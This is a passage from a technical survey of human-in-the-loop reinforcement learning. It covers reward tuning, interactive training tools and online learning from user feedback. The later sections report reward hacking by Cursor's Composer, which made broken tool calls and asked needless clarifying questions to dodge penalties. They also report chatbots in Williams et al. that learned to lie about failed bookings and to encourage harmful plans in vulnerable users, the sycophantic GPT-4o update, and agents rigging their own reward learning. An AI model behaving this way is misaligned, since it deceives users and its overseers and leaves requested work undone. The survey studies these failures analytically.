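and adjust the weights A and B after each run. If A is too small, nothing visible changes. If it is too large, the agent may move to the spot furthest from the walls and stay there. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, an account of the same project, calls tuning these weights by hand "mind-numbingly boring", since each run can take hours.

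Their alternative starts with an agent that an engineer has already trained to reach the goal. The designer compares short clips, and a reward model learns the preferred style. Fifty comparisons were enough in this task. The designer then sets a minimum task score instead of choosing weights, and the program adjusts the weight on style to

A = A_max × (current score − minimum) / (starting score − minimum).

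If the starting score is 150 and the minimum is 130, style gets its full weight at 150, half of it at 140, and none at 130. With a minimum of 150, the agent could not give up any performance and stayed close to the walls. As the researchers lowered the minimum towards 110, it stayed further from them. If the task reward takes away one point per second, a minimum of −15 means the agent must arrive within 15 seconds.

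The project also used potential-based shaping to keep the style reward from overwhelming the task. This is slightly puzzling, because exact potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy for the task alone stays close to the walls. Perhaps training ended before the agent returned to that policy. Microsoft Research's description also omits the discount factor from the shaping formula, and without it a small part of the style reward remains at every step.

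The researchers acted as the designer and had not yet run a user study. They did not know, for example, whether designers would prefer to watch training continuously or give feedback in batches. Starting from a competent agent shortens each round, but a designer still has to wait for the round to finish.

### How much tuning a reward needs

A long wait matters less if the first choice of weights usually works. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites research that found tuning even four reward weights surprisingly difficult, including in problems small enough for the agent's learned values to fit in a table. But *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which trained simulated people to use their arms, found their behaviour fairly robust to the choice of weights. In one task, any success bonus between 0.5 and 100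 gave 100% accuracy when the reward did not penalise effort.

These findings are compatible if the difficulty depends on whether the parts of the reward conflict. A bonus for success and a reward for moving closer to the target favour the same movements. The effort term favours staying still, and the simulated arm failed its task when that term's weight was too large. Similarly, the corridor's bonus for entering S1 conflicts with finishing.

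Controls that make it easier to request a change may not help people decide which change to make. In *MyoInteract* (2026), 12 people, eight of them new to reinforcement learning, used sliders and dials to set up the training of a simulated user. They generally found the interface intuitive and followed training through success rates and charts. Several then wanted to change the reward weights, for instance to make the movements less jittery.

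Adjusting the reward over several rounds can correct a poor first choice. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a human expert and a language model each reweighted the reward for a racing agent after seeing the results of the previous round. The expert's agent at first completed no races successfully and ran out of time in 94% of them, but it improved rapidly in later rounds. The expert made bigger changes than the language model, and the performance of the expert's agent varied more between rounds. The comparison involved only one expert and one task, so it doesn't establish which approach is better in general.

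### Changing a training run without restarting it

Many changes don't require a new training run. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) presents software that lets a person or another AI system change a neural network's training settings while training continues.

A *control server* sits between the person and the training program. If the person lowers the learning rate on a dashboard, the dashboard sends a command to the server, which queues it. The training program finishes its current *gradient step*, a single update of the network's parameters, then applies the command and continues training. It reports its loss, a measure of error, to the server, which updates the charts on the dashboard. Other commands pause training, change the mix of data, reset part of the network, or save and load checkpoints.

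Loading an earlier checkpoint can start a new *branch*, which keeps its own history and later checkpoints. The dashboard can draw together several branches from the same checkpoint. The server logs every command so that someone can replay the interventions later. Replaying them will give the same network only if the random choices in training are also the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested the software in three case studies:

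*A person adjusting the learning rate.* In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an expert watched GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, train on Wikipedia text and adjusted the learning rate based on the training charts. The expert's run reached a lower loss on held-out text than a run whose learning rate fell in a straight line from 0.00001 to zero. Zhang and colleagues compared one expert with one fixed schedule and did not search for another fixed schedule that might have done as well.

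OpenAI's language model o4-mini read the training log at every step and chose whether to double the learning rate, halve it or leave it alone. The researchers had deliberately set the starting rate at 0.005, 500 times the starting rate in the first study. Nine halvings would bring it back to about 0.00001. The language model lowered the rate and training recovered, whereas the comparison run kept the bad rate throughout. The study shows that the language model could fix an obvious fault, which is much easier than improving on a sensible setting.

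*Adding data from users.* NeuralOS is a model that imitates a computer's operating system by predicting the next image on the screen. Over 14 days, the researchers collected 746 recordings of people using it online and added them to a training run in progress. Attempts to open the Firefox browser usually failed before this and typically succeeded afterwards. The evidence is a set of before-and-after examples. The researchers did not compare this approach with collecting the same recordings first and then training on them in the ordinary way, so the improvement may come entirely from the data rather than from when it was added.

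Existing practice is a stronger argument for the software than these results are. Engineers already intervene in large training runs by stopping and restarting them. Zhang and colleagues mention Meta's language model OPT, whose training required at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures. Intervening through a server that keeps a log is tidier, whether or not it produces better models.

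None of the three studies used reinforcement learning, where going back to a checkpoint is harder. GPT-2 was trained on the same text whatever learning rate the expert chose, but an agent's policy affects the experience it learns from. If a designer restores an old policy but keeps the current replay buffer, an off-policy agent will keep learning from experience collected on the branch the designer rejected. A full rollback must therefore also restore the buffer and any reward model.

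### Prototyping language-model agents

The prompt is usually the quickest part of a language-model agent to change. Editing it gives a designer new behaviour in seconds, but doesn't change the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

In *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz*, Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro (2025) prototyped SocraBot, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that follows what an engineer says and does on screen while designing an engine bracket, and offers questions and suggestions. The researchers could pause a recording of any of 15 earlier sessions, generate the message SocraBot would have sent at that moment, edit the prompt, and try the same moment again. When they asked for suggestions, the model gave only design advice, not tips about the software, so they split one long prompt into three shorter ones.

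Trying two prompts at the same point in a recording keeps the engineer's situation constant, which a live test can't do. However, the recorded engineer can't react to a new message. GPT-4o can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a better answer on a single retry may be due to chance.

The researchers therefore tested SocraBot live. One of them acted as the operator and decided when to request a message and whether to send it. In the first round, the model often misidentified which stage of the task the engineer had reached. For the second round, they used a separate prompt to identify the stage and let the operator correct the result before the model wrote a message.

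| Group | Engineers | Average score of the bracket, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5 | 1.0 |
| First version of SocraBot | 5 | 1.6 |
| Second version of SocraBot | 5 | 4.4 |

The second version did much better, but the operator corrected about half of the model's judgements, so the score of 4.4 reflects the work of GPT-4o and a person together. A third round with the same prompts and no corrections would have shown how well SocraBot works alone.

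The researchers learned from this and recorded 49 sets of changes to their code and prompts, but GPT-4o did not learn. If they had trained the model on the operator's corrections, the method would have resembled DAgger.

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that click and type for a user. The researchers' tool, AgentUXlab, lets people build different versions of such an agent for a website and run them in a browser without writing code. For example, a designer for a coffee shop could compare an agent that keeps asking the customer questions with one that places the order and reports back. The researchers tried the tool with 14 participants. AgentUXlab, too, prototypes how people interact with an agent, not how the agent learns.

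As with any snapshot test, the best prompt for today's model may not be the best one if the team later trains the model.

### What a team needs

The systems differ widely in what people can change and how long they wait.

| System | What people can change | When they can see a result | Does the agent learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERO | Training exercises | During play | Yes |
| Staged behaviours in Lunar Lander | Goals, behaviours and demonstrations | After 90 minutes for the final policy | Yes |
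| Co-Explorer | Ratings, settings and the agent's memory | Within seconds, though some people noticed no learning | Yes |
| Level-testing agent | Demonstrations, corrections and the level | After 1 to 13 minutes of training | Yes |
| Style from preferences | Preferred style and minimum task score | After a run that can take hours | Yes |
| Interactive Training | Training settings, data and checkpoints | Over the gradient steps after a change | Yes |
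| SocraBot | Prompts and the operator's corrections | As soon as the model answers | No |

Short training runs let designers test more changes in a day. In eight hours, one machine could train the level-testing agent for the city 36 times, but could finish only one run with the tuned reward. Starting from a competent agent or practising one part of a task can shorten the wait. But a short run shows only early learning. In the earlier example of designs A and B, B took 40 episodes to catch up, so a designer who always stopped after 20 would keep rejecting it. Promising changes need a longer run before the team adopts them.

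**Branching and rollback.** People will try riskier changes if they can undo them. Co-Explorer's users could undo a change to the sound but not a mistaken rating, and a designer needs to be able to undo both. Rollback can't reverse effects outside the computer, such as a broken cup or a sent email.

An agent that is still learning will probably change even if its reward stays the same. To find out what a new reward contributed, the team has to also continue training from the same checkpoint under the old reward, for the same number of steps, and compare the two resulting agents.

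**Controls are easier to use when they are in the designer's own terms.** For example, "arrive within 15 seconds" is easier to choose than a ratio of style to task reward. A slider doesn't help if it is still labeled "reward weight". The team also has to check that each control works as labeled, because a style that a reward model has learned from 50 comparisons may not be quite the style the designer meant.

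For every change, the team should record the checkpoint, the random seed, the setting and the reason for changing it. The record should also include the branches that the team abandoned. Without them, a colleague can't tell whether the successful branch was the first attempt or the thirtieth. Saved clips and scores also let designers check whether their standards have shifted.

**Limits on what an unfinished agent can affect.** An agent that picks a random action 10% of the time has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in a task of 30 steps. A random action in a game might lose a life, but one by a computer-use agent can change a person's files or place a real order. The coffee-shop agent should therefore learn on a copy of the website, with no working payment card. The surrounding system has to enforce these limits, because training can change the policy's behaviour at any step.

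### An illustration with two branches

In a hypothetical example, a simulated robot has trained for ten hours to carry cups of coffee, and it delivers 60% of them without a spill. The designer thinks a penalty for jerky movement would help. The team starts ten runs from the same checkpoint, five with the penalty and five without. Each run has a different random seed and lasts two more hours. The team then tests each final policy on 200 deliveries.

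| | Deliveries without a spill, by run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 66%, 71%, 63%, 70%, 65% | 67% |
| With the penalty | 74%, 69%, 78%, 72%, 77% | 74% |

Without the matched runs, the designer would see a rise from 60% to 74% and credit the penalty with all 14 points, even though half would have come from two more hours of training. The 95% interval for the remaining 7 points is about 2 to 12, so the penalty probably helps, but its benefit could be small.

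The team needed several seeds because the ranges of the two branches' results overlap. If it had run each branch once, it could have drawn any of 25 pairs of results. In two of those pairs, the old reward scores higher, 71% or 70% against 69%, and the designer would have dropped a useful change.

Ten runs of two hours take 20 hours of computing. If each test takes six minutes, testing adds another hour. At $2 an hour, the comparison costs $42. It takes just over two hours on ten machines, or most of a day on one. The designer then needs another 50 minutes to watch ten 30-second clips from each policy. One shared run and ten branches take 30 hours of computing before testing, whereas training all ten agents from scratch would have taken 120.

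Branching from a single checkpoint saves computing time, but every branch inherits that checkpoint's behavior. A robot from another training run might already move smoothly and gain nothing from the penalty. Repeating the comparison from a second, independently trained checkpoint would take 31 more hours of computing, including ten hours to train that checkpoint.

A designer with six ideas instead of one can compare all six with the same five unchanged runs. That takes 35 runs and 70 hours of training, instead of 120 hours for six separate comparisons. With six ideas, however, one may look good by luck, so before building on the winner, the team should repeat its comparison with new seeds, which takes another 20 hours of training.

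## Learning from users after release

After release, a company can keep training an agent on what its users do. Unlike a designer who compares two branches of a training run, many of these users don't intend to shape the agent. A programmer who rejects a suggested line of code just wants it out of the way, but the rejection can make the agent less likely to suggest a similar line to someone else later that day.

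### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the user's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 the company began describing how it trains the model behind Tab on users' reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

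Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only if p is above 25%. For a threshold of 40%, the rewards would be 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

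The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that people would reject. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure whether programmers finished their work sooner.

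### Why the reactions have to be recent

Tab learns by a *policy gradient* method. Like COACH, it makes well-rewarded choices more probable and badly rewarded ones less probable, but it uses this reward instead of a trainer's rating. The method is on-policy, meaning that it learns from reactions to the current policy's choices, so the reactions already in the log are out of date once an update changes the policy.

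Suppose that at some point in a user's code, the old model suggests edit X 90% of the time and edit Y 10% of the time, while the updated model suggests each half the time. A log of 1,000 suggestions from the old model contains about 900 of X and 100 of Y. If the training program treats the log as if it came from the updated model, X gets too much weight. The program can correct for this by counting each X as 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 of a suggestion and each Y as 0.5/0.1 = 5, but then 100 reactions determine half of the result, which makes the result noisier. If the old model never suggested an edit, the log contains no reactions to it, and no correction can supply them.

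Cursor releases each new checkpoint of its Tab model to users and collects their reactions before the next training step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

### A coding agent with a five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that companies mostly train such agents on simulated coding tasks. A simulated computer can be very close to a real one, but it is much harder to simulate the person giving the instructions. Training on real use avoids having to. Each cycle goes as follows:

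1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. A program turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

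This takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the model Cursor is training. Even then, the rewards are noisy and each update needs a large batch. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without sample sizes or margins of error, and no one has independently replicated them. The improvements are also small. If 80% of edits had survived before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82%. Composer's rewards come from users' responses, so the training probably rewarded something close to surviving edits and fewer dissatisfied messages. Improvement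 on those measures shows that the training worked as intended, but is weaker evidence that the code got better.

### Avoiding blame instead of doing the task

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. Composer has to call tools to do things such as reading a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

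An agent can learn to make more broken calls even though nobody rewarded them. Suppose that on a hard task it makes a proper attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. One proper attempt in five succeeds and earns 1, and the others earn −1, so the average is −0.6. Because this average is negative, training with the policy-gradient rule makes proper attempts less probable. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so broken calls become more probable. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

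In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Tab's reward has the same structure, since showing nothing earns 0. That suits Tab because nobody asked for the suggestion, but a Composer user has asked for an edit, so a needless question wastes their time and leaves the work undone. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if left unchecked. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

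Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but harder to get away with, because people who want to finish their work object to behavior that would pass a benchmark. This holds only if users' annoyance affects the reward. In both of Cursor's examples it didn't, because one rule discarded the evidence and the other did not penalize needless questions.

Cursor later trained Composer 2.5 with another kind of signal. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint where the agent made a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after it tried to use one that didn't exist. Training then makes the agent's choices there more like the ones it would have made with the hint. The announcement mentions using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 but doesn't mention the loop with users, so it's unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from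 users.

### Learning from what the user says next

A user's reply can show both that the agent went wrong and how it should have acted, as in "you should have checked the file first". The system in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both. A second model scores each of the agent's turns as 1, −1 or 0 based on the user's next message. If the message contains a useful correction, this model also condenses it into a hint.

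The system then compares the agent's word choices with and without the hint. Suppose the agent would begin its reply with "Checking" 10% of the time without the hint and 60% with it. The difference in log-probability is log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. Training raises the probability of "Checking" without the hint, so that the agent behaves as if it remembered the correction. To keep a single hint from changing the agent too much, the system caps this difference at 1.

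A correction may apply to one request or to all of them. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) sort each part of a follow-up message by comparing it with the original task. A part is a *Fix* if every fully satisfactory reply would have to meet its demand, as with a factual correction, and training on it changes the model's default behaviour. It is a *Spec* if only some satisfactory replies would meet the demand, as with a request for an analogy about kitchens. A second set of trained weights, the Specialist, learns when such a refinement is appropriate. Anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, is *Null* and has no effect on training. In a sample of real conversations, one of the models they trained classed 19.4% of the parts as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Null, so a system that treated every follow-up message as a general correction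 would mostly learn from parts that should not change its default behaviour.

Shopping agents can also learn from what people buy. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a model on logs from Jingyan, the shopping agent of the Chinese retailer JD.com. They first rewarded the model for ranking purchased products near the top of its list, then trained it on corrections in shoppers' messages. The purchased product came first in 42.1% of test sessions, compared with 26.8% before training. The share of replies that dealt with the shopper's complaint rose from about 54% to 60%.

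The same language model that identified the complaints used for training also judged whether the complaint had been dealt with. In one published example, a shopper wanted an outfit that could arrive the same day, and the original agent listed sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model said it had filtered for same-day delivery, and the judge accepted this. But the trained model's list included two of the brands that the original reply had marked for next-day delivery. They may have been different products, but the example doesn't establish that the claim was true.

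### Real users and simulated ones

These methods look similar on paper, but their tests involved people to very different degrees.

| Work | Source of the feedback | How the result was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, on Composer | Cursor's users | A/B tests with users |
| Zhang and colleagues, on shopping | Logs of real shoppers | Logged purchases and a language model's judgement |
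| Li and colleagues, first test | A language model playing the user | A benchmark of new requests |
| Li and colleagues, second test | Logs of real conversations | Benchmarks and a model that predicts satisfaction |
| Wang and colleagues, on OpenClaw-RL | Language models playing three users | Whether the agent's first reply suited the simulated user |

Li and colleagues tested their method with both simulated and real users. A language model used as an annotator found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of the tasks with simulated users, but in only 50.4% of those with real ones. Matching the kinds of task changed the figures only slightly, to 96.7% and 54.0%. Training on simulated feedback raised one model's average benchmark score from 49.8 to 53.2. Training on real conversations raised the same model's win rate against the logged replies by only about one percentage point, though its score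 on an instruction-following test rose by nearly four points. Results from simulated users probably overstate how quickly an agent would learn from real ones.

OpenClaw-RL's main test with personal agents used only simulated users. A language model played a student who wanted homework answers without telltale formatting, a teaching assistant who wanted feedback of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The agent counted as adapted once its first reply suited the user in three sessions in a row. Adapting took 10.3 sessions on average when the three users shared one model, compared with 14.5 for Mem0, a system that stores notes about the user instead of changing the weights. When each user had a separate model, the averages were 15.0 and 15.1, so training had practically no advantage. A short note could express any of these preferences, but real users' preferences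 are often harder to put into words.

In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had 30 real people each complete 20 writing or visual-design tasks with an agent. For 20 of the participants, the agent adapted between tasks, either by writing notes and procedures to read later or by changing its weights. The success rate of its first attempts rose by 4.5–12.9% with notes and 4.5–20.9% with weight changes. Only five people tested each method in each kind of task. The participants also knew they were adapting an agent, and they edited its files and marking criteria as well as writing messages, so they gave much richer feedback than most users of a product would.

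### When an agent can choose what it learns

All these systems treat the user's reaction as information about what the agent should do, but the agent's behaviour also affects that reaction. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study what can go wrong when an agent learns its reward function while maximising it.

In the paper's main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to aim for. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Succeeding as a banker is easy and earns 10, while succeeding as a doctor is harder and earns 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximises reward asks the mother, and so chooses the answer while appearing to learn it.

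Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. Let P(h|π) be the probability of history h under policy π, and let e(h) be the average reward function that the agent would learn from that history. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h|π) e(h)

is the same for every policy, at the start and from any later point. Here the sum is the banker's reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father, so the condition fails.

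An agent may even accept a guaranteed loss to rig the process. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point, whichever career the child ends up with. Asking her is now worse by the banker's standard (9 instead of 10) and by the doctor's (0 instead of 1). The child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

The agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent in a small grid containing a pile of money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. The agent could ask either parent which career to pursue, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither and went for the money. Until it asked, it considered the two careers equally likely, so it valued the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the doctor's standard it earned −0.1, when fetching the stethoscope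 would have earned 0.9. Composer's broken tool calls similarly kept unfavourable evidence out of training, although Composer's engineers wrote its reward rule.

An agent can sometimes gain by manipulating its goal even when the learning process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that changes its goal to a win for the other side. Whether or not it presses the button, the goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by pressing it, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

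The stronger condition is that the learning process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change. One way to do this is to use the answer a person would have given if the agent had followed some fixed policy. In the grid, the agent could maximise whatever reward the mother would name if it went straight to her, whether or not it does. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be the rating a user would have given if the chatbot had never tried to influence them, but nobody can observe that rating. Armstrong and colleagues accept that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

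Their agents know how the learning process works and plan accordingly. A language model trained on ratings can learn to mislead users without such planning. If some replies happen to win approval by misleading the user, training makes them more common, just as it does with replies that win approval by being useful.

### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeatedly training chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe.

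In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the chatbot badly if it admitted one. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or sometimes to cast doubt on whether the user should travel. In a therapy setting, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence gave the chatbot good ratings for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

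Few real users would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users reward it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating everyone else appropriately.

Training favours giving different replies to different users because this earns the highest average rating. Suppose 98% of users like sensible advice and dislike encouragement, the other 2% have the opposite preference, and each user gives 1 for a reply they like and −1 for one they don't. Sensible advice for everyone earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and encouragement for everyone earns −0.96. Encouragement for the 2% and sensible advice for the rest earns 1. A company watching average satisfaction would see a small improvement, from 0.96 to 1, and someone who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance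 of seeing none from the affected users.

The safeguards had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

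Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The 2% figure came from their design and isn't an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. Their descriptions of vulnerable users also implied that these users were gullible, although the result held in a version without this clue. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit a small group of users, if such a group exists and the model can recognise it. How often this happens in products remains unknown from these experiments.

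### The GPT-4o rollback

A real case followed within months, though it involved flattery rather than targeted deception. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

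In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI later explained, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

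*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, says that a few testers found the model slightly "off", but that users' favourable reactions in A/B tests persuaded OpenAI to release it anyway. If people like flattery at first, a flattering model will get good ratings in training and again in a short trial, so those tests could hardly have caught the problem. The same concern applies to Cursor's A/B results, although users can judge code more reliably than a compliment because code has to run.

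This explanation comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check it by retraining the model with the ratings left out. The episode also doesn't settle whether companies should use such ratings at all. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

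Later work has added evidence about reward hacking in live products, mainly from Cursor, but less evidence about manipulation. The 2026 studies of shopping agents, selective learning and OpenClaw-RL mainly measured whether agents satisfied users or performed better on benchmarks. A chatbot that had learned to mislead 2% of its users could still score well on many of those measures.

### Users who don't know that they are training

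A programmer who uses Tab every day may never have heard of reinforcement learning. If intention doesn't matter, she interacts with Tab's learning, as does the shopper whose clicks retrain a product. A new checkpoint may reach her within two hours, and she may adapt too, perhaps by accepting suggestions less carefully once most of them are good. A definition that requires an intention to teach, like Knox's, would exclude her and probably most of the people whose ratings shaped GPT-4o.

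Interaction usually means that each side can respond to the other, but when Tab changes, a user can't tell whether her own rejections had anything to do with it. If she makes 200 of the 400 million daily requests, she supplies one in two million. She also isn't trying to teach Tab when she rejects a suggestion, and she may dismiss a good one because she is in the middle of a thought.

She does influence the model, but she wouldn't be able to see her effect even if she were told about the training. Someone with a personal OpenClaw-RL model might notice after 15 sessions that it had learned their preferences, even if nobody had told them it could. Whether users can see their effect on a model depends more on how many people share it than on what they know.

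Consent is a separate matter, and it requires users to know that the agent is learning from them. A company could argue that users benefit from the improvements, that asking about every update would be tiresome, and that the people who volunteer may not be typical. A practical argument against drawing attention to the training is that users who know about it can try to steer the agent. Williams and colleagues list deliberate steering towards harmful behaviour as one source of bad feedback.

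These arguments are stronger for low-stakes signals, such as a rejected line of code, than for a conversation about drug use. They also tend to address only consent to data use. Training on recent reactions means trying each new checkpoint on users, which exposes them to any faults that the company's tests missed. Someone who refuses to let a company store their conversations may still receive those checkpoints, so meaningful consent would cover both the use of their data and their exposure to new checkpoints.

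Withdrawing consent is also difficult. Users can't open and edit a change to the model's weights, as people could with the agent's notes in Wang, Gandhi and colleagues' study, and deleting the conversation that caused the change doesn't reverse it.

**Conflicts between users** arise because a shared model has only one set of weights. If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a model that can't tell them apart will score higher by always being brief. A model that can distinguish the two groups can satisfy both, but the same ability allowed Williams and colleagues' chatbot to single out vulnerable people. Li and colleagues' separation of Fixes from Specs partly solves the problem by letting the model learn one person's taste without making it everyone's default, provided the model sorts the feedback correctly.

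Users' interests can conflict even when every user is satisfied. In OpenClaw-RL, three simulated users adapted one model faster together than separately, which suggests that their preferences were compatible. One of them, a student, wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them. A real teacher would want to know who did the homework, but the simulated teacher rated only the friendliness of the comments, so the training signal didn't include that interest.

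## Evaluating an agent during training

Cursor tests each new checkpoint of Composer and uses the result to help decide whether to release it. The result doesn't show whether the training run is going well, or whether the people involved are helping the agent learn. Suppose the latest checkpoint of a coffee-carrying robot delivers 60% of its cups without a spill. The robot might be getting worse, down from 70% yesterday, or it might have reached 60% just as soon without its trainer. A team needs a different test for each of these questions.

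### How good a checkpoint is

To measure one checkpoint, the team switches learning off, decides how many episodes to run, and tests the saved policy on fresh episodes that resemble its eventual use. If the released agent won't take random exploratory actions, the test should leave them out too. With *n* independent episodes and a true success rate *p*, the standard error of the measured rate, roughly the typical size of its chance error, is

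√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a success rate of *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 50 episodes, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 14 points either side of the score. Halving the interval takes four times as many episodes. The team has to choose the number of episodes in advance, because if it stops as soon as the score looks good, it will often stop on a lucky streak.

An average also counts all failures equally. A robot that spills 40% of its cups gets the same score as one that spills 39% and throws 1% at customers, so the team should count serious failures separately.

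### Where the run is heading

Testing two checkpoints on 50 episodes each is an unreliable way to tell whether an agent is improving. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 10 points, so the scores could easily rise from 50% to 56% even if the true success rate fell. Fitting a line through the scores of many checkpoints works better. Suppose the team tests ten evenly spaced checkpoints on 50 episodes each, and the true success rate rises by 2 points from each checkpoint to the next. The standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.8 points per checkpoint, so the team will usually detect the rise, even though the 2-point difference between neighbouring checkpoints is much smaller than the random error in measuring it.

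A line fitted to checkpoint scores describes only the training so far. The walking robot in *ReLVis* learned a successful gait and then forgot it, and a line fitted before it forgot would have sloped upwards. To judge how far to trust such lines, the team can record a prediction for each checkpoint before testing it. If past predictions have typically missed by 10 points, a predicted gain of 3 points is a poor reason to continue an expensive run.

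Continuing several branches from the current checkpoint would also show the range of places where this run could end up.

### Whether the people helped

An agent usually improves with practice, so improvement during training doesn't show that the trainer caused it. The team needs a comparison group with the same amount of human time and computing. If a trainer spends five hours correcting a robot as it practises, someone should spend five hours on the comparison group too, perhaps recording demonstrations or improving the reward before the run starts. A third group, with no human time beyond the basic set-up, would show whether the five hours helped at all. Time spent watching the robot, as HIL-SERL's operator did, also counts as human time.

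Some earlier experiments meet part of this standard. Christiano and colleagues matched the number of questions but used a program in place of trainers, and Rahtz and colleagues matched only part of the human time.

Several trainers are necessary because people differ in how well they teach. Let σ_T be the standard deviation between trainers and σ_R the standard deviation between runs with the same trainer. With T trainers and R runs each, the average result has a standard error of

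√(σ_T² / T + σ_R² / (T × R)).

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between trainers (σ_T) and 6 points between runs by the same trainer (σ_R). One trainer with 20 runs gives a standard error of 10.1 points, while ten trainers with two runs each give 3.4. Both designs take 100 hours of human time at five hours per run. Even with ten such trainers in each group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a 5-point advantage would remain uncertain.

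The team should assign trainers to the groups at random and have the final policies graded by people who don't know which group each policy came from. If each trainer tries both methods, half the trainers should start with each method, because they will probably teach better the second time.

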